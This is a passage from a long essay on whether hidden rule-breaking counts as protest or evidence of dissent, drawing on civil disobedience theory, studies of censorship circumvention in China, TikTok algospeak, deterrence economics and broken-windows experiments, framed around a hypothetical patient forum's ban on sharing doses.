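She seems to break King's rule, since she evades the law and avoids the penalty. But King says in the same letter that if he had lived in Hitler's Germany, he would have aided and comforted Jews even though it was illegal. Helping them openly would probably have got them killed. On the most charitable reading, King meant his rule for campaigns to change a law and would not have applied it to a rescue.

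Demanding openness of the farmer would be strange too. If she gave fair notice, the marshals would be waiting at the barn, and if she confessed afterwards, she might close the route to the next person. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, complained in his *Narrative* (1845) that some helpers talked so publicly about the underground railroad that they had made it an "upperground railroad". He thought this did nothing for the people still in slavery and put their masters on guard. Accepting a penalty can prove a lawbreaker's sincerity because the penalty falls on her. Here much of the harm would fall on the fugitive, and she has no right to prove her sincerity by endangering him.

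In *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, Delmas defends such acts on the basis of their purpose. She calls a principled breach of law uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or deeply offensive, so her definition of civil disobedience is close to Rawls's. But she denies that uncivil acts are always wrong. She points out that activists who used deception and force against a slave patrol were defending enslaved people's lives and freedom. They were not trying to persuade onlookers, so it makes little sense to fault them for not persuading anyone.

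Delmas gives a fuller account in her book *A Duty to Resist* (2018). According to Smith (2019), in *Book Review*, Delmas grounds the duty to resist in a natural duty of justice, in fairness, in the obligations of political membership, and in a Samaritan duty to help people who need rescuing. Philosophers have used such principles to argue that people must obey the law, and Delmas argues that the same principles can also require people to break it under unjust conditions. The Samaritan duty fits the farmer best, because a man in danger has reached her barn and she can help him at some risk to herself.

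Delmas limits this defence. She claims no general right to uncivil disobedience, though some philosophers claim one for civil disobedience, and she thinks each type needs its own justification. Hiding the man is easier to justify than shooting at the patrol chasing him. Smith adds that Delmas doesn't want everyone to decide for themselves what justice requires, but finds it unclear what theory of justice she relies on. Delmas needs one to deal with people who are sincere and wrong. A slave-catcher who secretly broke a northern state's law against kidnapping might have believed that he was returning property to its owner. That would also be conscientious evasion, as secret and sincere as the farmer's, so we can't condemn it without making a judgment about slavery.

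### Justified acts that say nothing

The dispute over hidden lawbreaking conflates whether an act is justified with whether it communicates anything. Fennell's examples in *Order with Outlaws?* help separate the two questions. The lunch-counter sit-ins were justified and sent a clear message. Fennell also imagines a racist restaurant owner who refuses to serve Black customers although the law now requires him to. His message can be just as clear, but his act is unjustified. Her shoplifter, who steals a scarf she could easily have bought, has neither a justification nor a message. The farmer in Ohio has a justification but no message.

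Rawls and Delmas can therefore agree that the farmer isn't addressing the majority and that she may be entitled to act anyway. An act can be right without being a protest. People who approve of a covert act often want to call it civil disobedience because the name associates it with Gandhi and King, but calling it a protest raises the question of who its audience was meant to be.

Some lawbreakers hide their identity but still address the public. In 1971 a group of radical peace activists broke into an FBI office, stole more than a thousand documents and passed them to reporters without giving their names. The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page, and the FBI ended a secret programme aimed at political groups.

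Delmas makes a related point about Deep Throat, the informant who secretly told the *Post* about President Nixon's part in the Watergate scandal. His anonymity did not turn the public against him or in favour of Nixon. She argues that nobody has shown that covert tactics in general alienate people, since critics mostly extrapolate from research on violent protest. Her complaint about the critics is fair, but Deep Throat is a favourable example for her case, because reporters could check what he told them, and once they had, his identity mattered much less.

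A forum member could protest the ban by opening a second account and posting an argument against it, with her own dose as an illustration. Readers could weigh the argument without knowing who wrote it, although they couldn't be sure that she was a patient. So hidden lawbreaking can be a protest if the lawbreaker hides her identity but states her objection openly. Most of the forum's 3,000 evaders instead use their ordinary accounts and hide the rule-breaking that could have served as their protest.

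### People who cannot safely speak

The American political scientist James C. Scott thought that scholars who look only for open protest miss most of what powerless people do. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) draws on about two years he spent in a rice-growing village in Malaysia. Poor villagers there rarely confronted landlords or officials, who could easily ruin them. Instead, they dragged their feet, pilfered, pretended not to understand, and complied only for show. Scott called this everyday resistance, which needs little planning and works best when nobody has to admit to it.

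One of Scott's cases was the zakat, an Islamic tithe on rice that farmers had to pay to the authorities. Farmers understated how much land they had planted, handed over less grain than they owed, or delivered grain that was wet or full of straw. They complained that none of it came back to the village's own poor. They organised no petitions or demonstrations, and most of the tithe went unpaid. Scott called a later article on the subject *Resistance without Protest and without Organization* (1987). The title largely supports Rawls's position because it separates resistance from protest. Scott claimed that these farmers were resisting, and his claim did not depend on their addressing anyone.

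Scott would object, though, to treating public silence as a sign that people have nothing to say. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he contrasts the deference that subordinates perform for the powerful with the "hidden transcript", his term for what they say among themselves. An official who asks a poor tenant about the tithe will mostly hear agreement. A forum member risks far less than the tenant, but if she fears losing the only people who understand her illness, she may also praise the moderation in public and complain about it in private messages.

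Scott also did not require pure motives. A farmer who hands over less than the full tithe keeps more rice for his family, and Scott thought it absurd to disqualify his resistance on that ground, when the conflict was about who got the rice. This seems right about the village, but it leaves the individual farmer's motives hard to interpret, because he would have gained by handing over wet grain even if he had thought the tithe perfectly fair.

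Scott also made only modest claims about what these methods achieve, and warned against romanticising them. He noticed that officials often keep quiet about evasion too, because publicising it would show how unpopular their policy is. With both sides keeping quiet, a great deal of resistance can go on without the public hearing of it.

### What many silent acts can reveal

Evasion can be informative even if nobody intends a message by it. In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice used the example of measles to separate what a sign indicates from what a speaker means. A doctor can learn from a child's spots that he has measles, although he isn't telling her anything by having them. With evasion, the evidence may become clear only when someone looks at many cases together.

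Peñalver and Katyal (2007), in *Property Outlaws*, make an argument of this kind about property law. They distinguish expressive outlaws, who break the law to send a message, from acquisitive outlaws, who want the property. They argue that both have led societies to reconsider who should own what, so the law should avoid deterring nonviolent lawbreaking too heavily. One of their cases is the settlement of the American West. A settler who built a cabin on land he had no title to wanted a farm and did not need an audience, but a legislature could still learn a good deal about its land laws from thousands of settlers doing the same.

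Fennell finds this claim about information the most compelling part of their article, and she distinguishes three kinds of information that lawbreaking can convey. She says little about secrecy, but secrecy affects each kind differently.

Lawbreaking can show how strongly people want something, at least when the penalty is significant. Hiding reduces the expected penalty. If the forum's system catches one evader in five and suspends each for ten days, a member who evades it loses two days of access on average, while one who posts openly loses ten. Her evasion therefore shows only that posting was worth about two days of access to her, plus the trouble of learning the shorthand. Fennell warns that leniency weakens the signal in the same way. In many settings she would keep penalties high enough to test the lawbreaker's commitment, as long as the authorities don't step in so early that nobody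 hears of the breach.

Lawbreaking can also let people see what life under a different rule would be like, as Marlinspike argued. Some people with segregationist leanings changed their minds when they saw Black customers seeking service at a lunch counter. Secrecy removes most of this effect. The Ohio farmer's neighbours, for example, never saw the fugitive at her table.

Finally, a pattern of breaches can help to diagnose a fault in the system. Secrecy interferes less with this diagnosis if somebody can still count the breaches. But Fennell points out that the cause and the best remedy may have little to do with the broken law. The forum's evasion may be evidence less of a fault in the ban than of a fault in health services that let patients see a doctor only twice a year.

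Counting can also measure the wrong people. Slaveholders knew when someone had gone, and the 1850 census recorded about a thousand people who had escaped within the year and not been recaptured. That was some evidence of what enslaved people thought of slavery, though a poor measure of how many wanted to leave, since most had little chance of getting away. It was hardly any evidence of what farmers in Ohio thought, because a few hundred devoted helpers could have produced as many escapes as several thousand occasional ones, and outsiders could not tell which.

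Fennell suggests paying attention to people who break the law to get something they have been refused outright. The lunch-counter protesters were willing to pay the going rate for a meal, but the owners would not sell them one. Someone who steals a thing that is on sale at a competitive price mainly shows that he wants to pay less. In the forum, a member who could ring her doctor in the morning resembles the thief more than the protester. A member with no appointment for five months faces something closer to a refusal, even if she writes the same post.

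In *Property In-Laws*, Garnett doubts that property outlaws usually shake up rigid, outdated law. She suspects that they are more often responding to instability in a system whose rules have not yet settled. This fits a ban that is only a few months old. Some members may be posting disguised doses to find out what the system will let through, and may stop once they know. If so, counting these posts now would overstate how many people oppose the ban.

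People can protest a law without breaking it. *Uncivil Obedience* recounts that in April 1993, members of the National Motorists Association campaigned against the speed limit of 55 miles an hour on California freeways by refusing to exceed it. The disruption enraged the drivers around them, and a Highway Patrol spokesman said there was not much the police could do. Drivers who speed on an ordinary morning do break the law, but they are not protesting. An engineer who wanted to know whether Californians accepted the limit would still have learned more from the speeds of thousands of ordinary drivers than from a few slow cars, even if some of those drivers were just late for work.

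## Circumventing censorship, and what its extent shows

Rawls and King both ask a lawbreaker to act in public, where other people can hear her reasons, but a censor can stop them from hearing. If a government blocks criticism of its blocking, a citizen who objects under her real name may go to prison without reaching a single reader. Defenders of circumvention therefore don't ask people who evade censorship to do so publicly. Many also don't ask them to justify breaking the rule, because they think evaders are exercising a right that the censor is violating.

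David Kaye, then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression, makes the legal case for this view in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015). The report is about anonymity and encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. People often get some of both from a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends their traffic through another computer and hides where it came from.

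Kaye's argument starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 168 member states when he wrote. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. The European Court of Human Rights has reasoned that restricting the means of communication also restricts the communication, and Kaye counts encryption and anonymity tools among those means. Under heavy censorship, they may be the only means available. On this argument, a person who uses a VPN to read a blocked newspaper is exercising a right that Article 19 protects.

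She doesn't have to give her name, either. While states were negotiating the Covenant, somebody proposed adding the words "anonymity is not permitted". The negotiators refused, partly because an author might need anonymity for protection.

An evader's motive hardly matters. The farmer in Ohio needed a good purpose to justify hiding a fugitive, but Article 19 covers information of all kinds, so a student who gets round a block to watch pop videos has the same right as a dissident. This makes evaders much easier to defend. It also means that many people could evade a block legitimately even if very few of them object to the censor.

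Kaye allows some restrictions, though none on holding opinions, which the Covenant protects absolutely. A restriction on expression, or on the tools for it, must pass three tests. It must rest on a precise and public law that doesn't give officials unlimited discretion, with a court or another independent body supervising its use. It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. And it must be necessary, not just useful or desirable, and be the least intrusive measure that would work.

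Kaye rejects most general measures. A ban on encryption takes privacy away from everyone in the country, including people who have never misused it. Compulsory back doors are weaknesses built into a product for the police, but criminals and foreign states can find them too. Kaye also rejects compulsory SIM card registration, and he objects when prosecutors treat the mere use of encryption as a sign of crime. He would accept a court order to decrypt particular messages of a particular suspect if a public law allows it and less intrusive methods are unavailable.

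Kaye was writing mainly about states, and he left a full account of companies' duties for later. If the forum adopted his tests, its ban on stating doses would pass the second, since it protects health. It would probably fail the others, because the ban is vague, no independent body supervises the system, and a labelled board for reports of one's own dose might be less intrusive. A narrower ban, with appeals to an outside body, might pass all three. A member who then disguised a dose couldn't cite Kaye in her defence, because a right to use private means of communication doesn't make every restriction on speech illegitimate. She would have a stronger case if the system also deleted arguments against the ban.

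### Free access for students in Beijing

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and much of the Western press. When Chen and Yang studied it for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), circumvention tools cost between nothing and $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated the use of VPNs. But estimates of the share of Chinese internet users who got round the Firewall ranged from about 1 to 8 per cent. This could be a sign that most people accepted the Firewall.

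In late 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already had a circumvention tool and divided the rest at random. About two-thirds received one of the best tools on the market, free for 18 months. Of these, 313 got only the tool, and the other 650 also got four months of encouragement to read blocked foreign news. The tool's server logged which foreign sites the students visited, as stated in the user agreement.

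Only 55 per cent of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever activated it. Missed emails can't fully explain this, because 86 per cent of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, led by Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read blocked foreign news.

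The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's, which had almost no effect. Four short quizzes followed, each worth $2.50, with answers that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began visiting the site and kept doing so after the payments stopped. On average, encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week to the time a student with access spent there. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. At the end of the experiment, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew the tool.

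Chen and Yang think initial interest was low mainly because students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, though they can't rule out other causes, such as habit. Fear doesn't explain the low interest very well. A few dollars would be a poor reward for risking arrest, and 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the logged tool to look at pornography at least once. Ignorance of censorship doesn't explain it either, since fewer than 1 per cent of students were unaware of it.

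The baseline survey gives a more direct reason not to equate low evasion with consent. About 69 per cent of students did not agree that they completely trusted China's central government. Students might have hidden their real opinions, so the researchers asked another random group to say only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which concealed each student's answer to the sensitive one. This method gave almost the same estimate, just under 70 per cent. The result shows that a population can leave a cheap means of evasion unused while holding reservations that would not show up in a count of evaders. It isn't evidence of mass opposition, because someone can trust a government a good deal without trusting it completely. At the end of the study, students who had not been reading foreign news rated their trust in the central government at an average of about 7.4 on a ten-point scale.

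Unlike Hume's peasant, who could not afford to leave his country, the students could easily afford to get round the Firewall. Their inaction therefore looks more like a choice, though one that censorship had partly produced. A student who has never read a blocked newspaper has little idea what she is missing. The same could happen in the forum, where a patient who joined after the ban may never have learned anything useful from another patient's dose, and so has no reason to look for one.

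Reading the news changed the students' opinions. Their trust in the central government fell by 1.58 points out of ten, and the share planning on graduate school abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21 per cent. They were no more likely to report joining a protest. Chen and Yang are careful not to claim that the students had moved closer to the truth. For instance, the encouraged students predicted on average that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, and it closed at 3,307.

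The results also call for caution because the participants were students at selective universities, and nearly a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey. Any effect would also be different if the whole country had taken part. Chen and Yang simulated giving every student the same access and encouragement, and in their model enough students looked for censored news to inform the entire student population. If the model is right, how often the same people evade the same Firewall could depend on whether someone had previously paid them to read a newspaper.

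### After China blocked Instagram

On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) used the block to study how people respond when they lose something they are used to.

The researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged to places in mainland China in September and October, along with more than two million tweets from a longer period. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, so anyone tweeting from the mainland was bypassing the Firewall. The researchers compared the mainland with Hong Kong, which is outside the Firewall. Since people who tag their location are not typical users, they also looked at app rankings and visits to Chinese-language Wikipedia.

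People rushed to get VPNs. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, four of China's 50 most popular free apps were VPNs on the day after the block. Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, reports in its summary of the study that one VPN rose from 1,229th to sixth in the iPhone rankings in a day. The software also let people reach Twitter, Facebook and everything else the Firewall blocked, and many signed up.

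Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They distinguish it from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious or angry enough to look for it, so more people should see what the censor has just hidden. With a gateway effect, fewer people should use the newly blocked service, because some don't bother with a VPN, but more should see material that was already blocked. In China, the newly blocked Instagram lost users, while Twitter, which was already blocked, gained them.

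Most of the newcomers to Twitter don't seem to have joined as dissidents. In Lantern's summary, about 80 per cent of the accounts they first followed dealt with entertainment or sport. Within two days, they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users. The block had brought apolitical people into political discussion, roughly the opposite of what a censor wants during a protest. The timing leaves some doubt about motives, since a few people may have installed a VPN to read about Hong Kong and then followed entertainment accounts as well.

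A later surge in circumvention began without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that when the authorities locked down Wuhan in January 2020, the number of people tweeting each day from identifiable places in China rose by as much as 40 per cent, then settled at about 10 per cent above its old level. Readers of Chinese-language Wikipedia viewed more pages about the crisis, but also more about dissidents and censored events from decades earlier. The researchers found no similar rise in views of unrelated political pages on the Italian, German, Persian or Russian versions, whose readers had also lived through early outbreaks but could use Wikipedia freely.

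An official who measured circumvention in August 2014 and took the low figure for consent would have had to conclude in October that a great many people had withdrawn it. That is hard to believe. They had mostly wanted to keep looking at photographs, and in 2020 they were frightened, or stuck at home with little else to do. Many of them may well have resented the Firewall, but they presumably resented it in the months when they weren't evading it too. (Much the same question arises when online age checks send people looking for VPNs.)

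A surge in evasion on the forum could be just as misleading. Suppose the system suddenly banned all links, and members moved to a private chat to keep sharing crossword puzzles. Some of them would soon be comparing doses there, even though neither the ban on doses nor their opinion of it had changed.

### Coded spelling on TikTok

The forum's shorthand has a real counterpart, called algospeak, on TikTok and other video platforms. People change words that they think an automated moderator will penalise, writing "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bian" for "lesbian". Taylor Lorenz, who reported on algospeak in the *Washington Post* in 2022, found sex workers who called themselves accountants.

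For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they disguised words in their videos. The creators tried to predict how the algorithm would read a video, then disguised the risky words, but not so much that their audience couldn't find it. They thought the moderation ignored context, made mistakes, seemed random, and was biased against marginalised groups. They were mostly trying to escape removals they considered unjustified, a motive that a count of coded words would not show. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common such motives are.

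TikTok has no published rule against the word "lesbian". A creator who disguises the word expects the filter to misclassify her post and is protecting herself from that mistake. She isn't secretly breaking a rule, so she isn't evading one on the definition used here. If half the forum's coded posts were like this, those posts would be good evidence that members distrust the filter but almost no evidence about whether they accept the ban.

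People also keep using coded words where there is no filter to evade. The linguist Adam Aleksic reports in *Algospeak* (2025) that schoolchildren now say "unalive" in the classroom. Some of them probably think it is the polite word.

Creators have to guess what a filter does because they can't see inside it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users sometimes work this out together, and treats their doing so as a form of everyday resistance, an idea associated with Scott. In one case, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's preview cropped the colleague out. Other users tried their own pictures, compared results and argued about the explanation. Twitter had tested the system for bias before releasing it, but had not anticipated how people would use it.

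Shen and colleagues divide such an audit into four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, they form and test explanations, and ideally somebody fixes it. Users don't need technical knowledge for this, and they sometimes notice what specialists miss. One company spent months removing bias from an image-captioning system, then learned from users that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

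These audits work because people share their results, which secret evaders can do only among themselves. But an audit may be hard for an enforcer to distinguish from evasion. A forum member who posts five versions of a sentence to find out which ones the system deletes looks much like someone searching for a way to state a dose. If the system suspends her for repeated attempts, it stops her from discovering that it can't interpret "half the usual amount".

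### Making a system harder to fool

Engineers usually describe people like her as attackers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can make a machine-learning system err or reveal information, and how to prevent it. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that the field tends to assume the attacker is in the wrong. They quote a call from the American military's research agency for systems "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be doing the deceiving. It could be a criminal, but also a protester hiding her face from a hostile government's cameras.

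They give three examples of attacks with good uses. A photographer can slightly alter a picture of a demonstration before publishing it, so that facial recognition software can't identify the people in it. Someone can find out whether a company used her face by testing whether a picture was in its system's training data, and perhaps take the company to court. A researcher can query a lender's secret model until its workings become clear, and may learn whether it takes race into account. A defence that stops these techniques stops the good uses along with the bad.

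Their next argument is about escalation. In a scenario they call "not-so-hypothetical", a state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest and the protesters wear masks. The state improves its software, the protesters find other disguises, and eventually the state switches from faces to irises or the way people walk. The scenario combines separate pieces of research, so it isn't a record of what any state has done, but each step is easy to understand. By the end, everyone who walks down the street is under closer surveillance, including people who never wore a mask.

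The forum could escalate in the same way. Its system might learn the nicknames for tablets, then the private shorthand, and then read private messages because members had moved there. Each step would look like a reasonable response to the last. But members also complain about the ban in private messages, and those who know the system reads them may stop complaining as well as stop sharing doses. The log would then show less evasion and less dissent, and the operators might think the ban had won members over.

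Albert and colleagues recommend that companies refuse to strengthen a system against the people it is used on where human rights are at risk, choose their customers accordingly, and build in logging and automatic shut-offs to discourage abuse. They admit that such voluntary measures have done little to stop authoritarian governments from misusing spyware.

Harassers and fraudsters can use the same openings. Albert and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They mean this as a warning against treating every evader as an enemy, but it is equally a reason not to leave the system easy to fool, since the robber can evade it too. Some anti-vaccine groups on Facebook used algospeak to avoid removal, calling themselves dance parties. After Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders, users invented misspelled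 versions. A 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found that posts under these versions were more concerned with self-harm than posts under the originals.

Kaye accepts that bullies hide behind anonymity and that terrorists use encryption, but he replies that the people they threaten need the same tools, as when someone uses a false name to escape a harasser, and that the police have many other ways to investigate a suspect. He adds that criminals will exploit any weakness a government puts into encryption. These are good reasons not to weaken encryption, but the last doesn't apply to a content filter, because making the forum's system better at recognising disguised doses doesn't make honest members more vulnerable to criminals.

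Kaye's preference for measures against particular people may be more useful there. Suppose a fraudster is selling counterfeit tablets in the forum under the nicknames patients invented. A better word filter would catch him along with several hundred patients. The system could instead look for behavior unique to him, such as sending the same offer to forty strangers and asking for payment in advance. This wouldn't work against a member who sincerely recommends a dangerous dose to a friend, because she behaves like the members whose advice is harmless.

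## The case for suppressing evasion

Defenders of suppression focus on how evasion affects the people around the evader, whereas those who would tolerate it tend to focus on her motives, her rights, and what others might learn from her. If an evader recommends a dangerous dose to a friend, the friend may end up in hospital whether the evader was protesting or only trying to help. Defenders of suppression also argue that widespread evasion is poor evidence of widespread dissent, because people often break rules they agree with.

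### Breaking a rule one would vote for

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard model of lawbreaking. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule when her gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. One chance in ten of a $1,000 fine gives an expected penalty of $100, so she will break the rule to gain $150 but not to gain $50. (If she dislikes risk, she will want rather more than $100.)

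In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the model to income tax. They assumed that the tax authority doesn't know what a taxpayer has earned. She knows exactly what tax she will pay on income she declares, but hiding income is a gamble. Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent, auditors check one return in ten, and she must pay 60 per cent on any hidden income they find. If she hides £1,000, she avoids £300 in tax and pays £600 one time in ten, or £60 on average. She will therefore hide at least some of her income, and all of it if she cares only about the average. The calculation is the same whether or not she thinks the tax is fair, so it applies even if she voted for the tax.

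The same can happen in the forum. Suppose that all 9,000 members support the ban on stating doses. Each values a forum without doses as much as five days of access, and an answer about her own tablets tonight as much as three. They would all vote for the ban, because if everyone posted doses, each would gain the equivalent of three days and lose the equivalent of five. But if safety declines in proportion to the number of members who post, one member's post reduces the forum's value to her by only about 48 seconds of access. A one-in-five chance of a ten-day suspension adds an expected loss of two days. The total is still less than the three days she gains, so she posts. If everyone reasons as she does, the ban fails despite unanimous support.

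Now suppose a better filter catches two evaders in five. The expected penalty rises to four days, and she obeys. She is also better off, because everyone else obeys too. She could therefore sincerely vote for the new filter even though she evaded the old one.

Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker looked for the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss, including the cost of fighting crime. Because enforcement is expensive, he did not conclude that a society should stop every crime. With police officers, this reasoning can justify leaving many minor offences alone. A filter can check another post for almost nothing, so the same reasoning favours catching far more offences.

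Cheap detection also allows milder penalties, because an authority can afford to catch more violations. A suspension of two and a half days with a four-in-five chance of detection and one of ten days with a one-in-five chance both give an expected suspension of two days. An authority with few inspectors may prefer rare, severe penalties, because raising a fine is cheaper than hiring staff. Such penalties are hard on a member who innocently writes "half the usual amount" and is suspended from the forum for ten days.

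The simple model probably predicts too much evasion. The American tax authority audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns each year, yet most people still declare most of their income. This is partly because employers report wages directly to the authority, which makes them hard to hide. But people also seem to care whether others are paying their share.

### What evaders take from people who comply

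During the Vietnam War, the American government decided how many men it needed each month, and local draft boards filled their quotas. A man who dodged the draft might have been right about the war, but his board called another man in his place.

This is an especially harsh case of free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without sharing the burden of providing it. Obedient members keep the forum safer by waiting for their appointments, and an evader enjoys that safety without waiting. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. On this view, an evader wrongs the members who complied, even if nobody copies her dose.

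The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system. Each spends one day a year entertaining the rest with records, stories and news. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Forum members chose to join, which brings them closer to accepting the benefit. But a member who thinks the ban does more harm than good can say that the others, by obeying it, are providing something she doesn't want. The free-rider argument is therefore much stronger against people who accept a rule than against people who reject it.

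Free riders break a rule even when everyone else keeps it, but other people would gladly keep it if they believed that others did too. In a drought, a household may willingly stop watering its lawn, then start again after hearing the neighbours' sprinkler every night. Rawls thought that even a well-ordered society would need penalties to assure willing people that others are complying.

Without that assurance, a small amount of evasion can grow quickly, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with a model of crowds. Suppose ten members follow a rule. One will break it whatever happens, another will break it if she sees one person do so, the next needs to see two, and so on. Soon all ten are breaking it, although nine would have kept it if everyone else had. If a moderator had stopped the first member, none of the others would have started.

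Some evidence for this comes from pedestrian crossings in Munich, where police fine people who cross on red and bystanders often scold them. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, watched people who arrived alone at a red light when no cars were coming. When nobody else crossed, 18.4 per cent did, compared with 44.8 per cent when they saw someone else cross. But the second figure comes from 29 people. The researchers also seem to have relied on ordinary pedestrians to cross first, so an unusually long red light, or something else about the moment, may have tempted both people. And those who followed may have concluded that nobody would scold them, without caring whether others kept the rule.

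Evasion can spread like this only if people know about it. Keuschnigg and Wolbring cite the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who argued that ignorance of how many people break a norm can keep the breaches from spreading. They also cite an experiment in which people misbehaved more after learning how much others had misbehaved. If that is right, an authority has a reason to keep its evasion figures secret, even though the public may need them to judge the rule.

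### Graffiti, litter and stolen envelopes

*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) describes six similar experiments in public places in the Dutch city of Groningen, in which breaches of one rule seemed to encourage breaches of another. In one, the researchers put up a sign forbidding graffiti in an alley where people parked bicycles, and attached a flyer from a non-existent sportswear shop to each handlebar. The alley had no bins. When the walls were clean, 33 per cent of the returning cyclists dropped the flyer or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69 per cent when graffiti covered the walls.

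| What people saw or heard | What some of them did | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles locked to a fence beside a sign forbidding it | Took a prohibited short cut through the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park despite a request to return them | Dropped a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers going off nearby | Dropped a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Stole an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
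| Litter around a postbox | Stole an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues explain this as a conflict between goals. People want to behave appropriately, but they also want to feel good now and to gain money or save effort. When they see that others have behaved inappropriately, their own wish to behave appropriately weakens. They may then break a different rule from the one they saw broken, which is why graffiti can lead to littering. The researchers doubt that people were just estimating their chance of being caught. Groningen's police generally tolerated littering but not theft, so litter was a poor guide to the risk of stealing.

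Keuschnigg and Wolbring prefer an explanation closer to Becker's, that disorder suggests nobody enforces the rules there. When they repeated the littering experiment at two Munich student residences, littering rose from 34.7 to 53.9 per cent after they scattered rubbish around the bicycle area. The rubbish condition always came a week after the clean one, so some students may just have been annoyed at finding a second flyer. They also left envelopes of money on the ground near postboxes. Wrecked bicycles nearby raised the share of people who stole an envelope from 13.3 to 20.4 per cent. The effect was clearest for €5 and disappeared for €100, perhaps because people think harder about the risk when more money is at stake.

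On either explanation, evasion increased without anyone rejecting the rule. The people who passed the dirty postbox presumably disapproved of theft as much as those who passed the clean one. If the results are sound, an authority that judged people's opinion of theft by the number of missing envelopes would have been badly wrong.

The theft results are also the least secure. Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, object that the observers might have been biased, that other differences between the conditions might have affected behaviour, and that repeated testing makes false positives more likely. For the littered postbox, Keizer and colleagues give a p-value of 0.047, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one they found if litter had no effect. But the chi-squared statistic printed beside it, 3.545, corresponds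 to a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Lanfear's *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (2017) reports a much larger test in Seattle, with a $5 note and 2,786 passers-by. The theft rate was 1.6 per cent in clean surroundings and 1.8 per cent amid litter and graffiti. With only 47 thefts, the experiment could have missed a small increase, but probably not a doubling. Disorder did make people less helpful, reducing the share who posted the letter from 10 to 6.2 per cent. Later results in Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach's *Disorder, Social Control, and Opportunity* cover 3,481 people and show a theft rate of 1.6 per cent in both conditions. A repeat in Oxford in 2022 also found no effect on theft. Volker's *Revisiting Broken Windows* (2017) used 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 Dutch neighbourhoods, and found a smaller effect than the original studies suggested.

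It still seems likely that people who see a minor rule broken become somewhat more willing to break one themselves. In the forum, members who can read the shorthand see others using it every day, so some of the 3,000 evaders may have started because they saw others do it. The evidence that tolerating small breaches leads to serious ones is much weaker. That idea, known as the broken windows theory, inspired New York's campaign against graffiti and other petty disorder in the 1990s. Petty crime fell afterwards, but Keizer and colleagues themselves say there is little evidence that the policing contributed much. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, notes that evaluations of such policing conflict and that aggressive versions have raised concerns about racial disparities in arrests.

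### White resistance to school desegregation

So far the case for suppression has relied on people who accept a rule and break it anyway. Most white people who resisted school desegregation in the American South, however, openly rejected the rule.

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. Two years later, about a hundred southern members of Congress signed a manifesto promising to use all lawful means to reverse the decision. Some of the resistance was open, as in 1957, when the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. But much of it was evasion. Several states passed pupil-placement laws, which did not mention race and let officials assign each child to a school on grounds such as academic preparation. Officials then sent nearly every Black child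 to a Black school. Ten years after *Brown*, fewer than 3 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

Prince Edward County, Virginia, followed the letter of *Brown*, which forbade segregated public schools, by closing all its public schools in 1959. White children went to a private academy, which relied on donations in its first year and then benefited for a time from public tuition grants and tax credits. Many Black children had no schooling for several years. The Supreme Court ruled against the closure in 1964.

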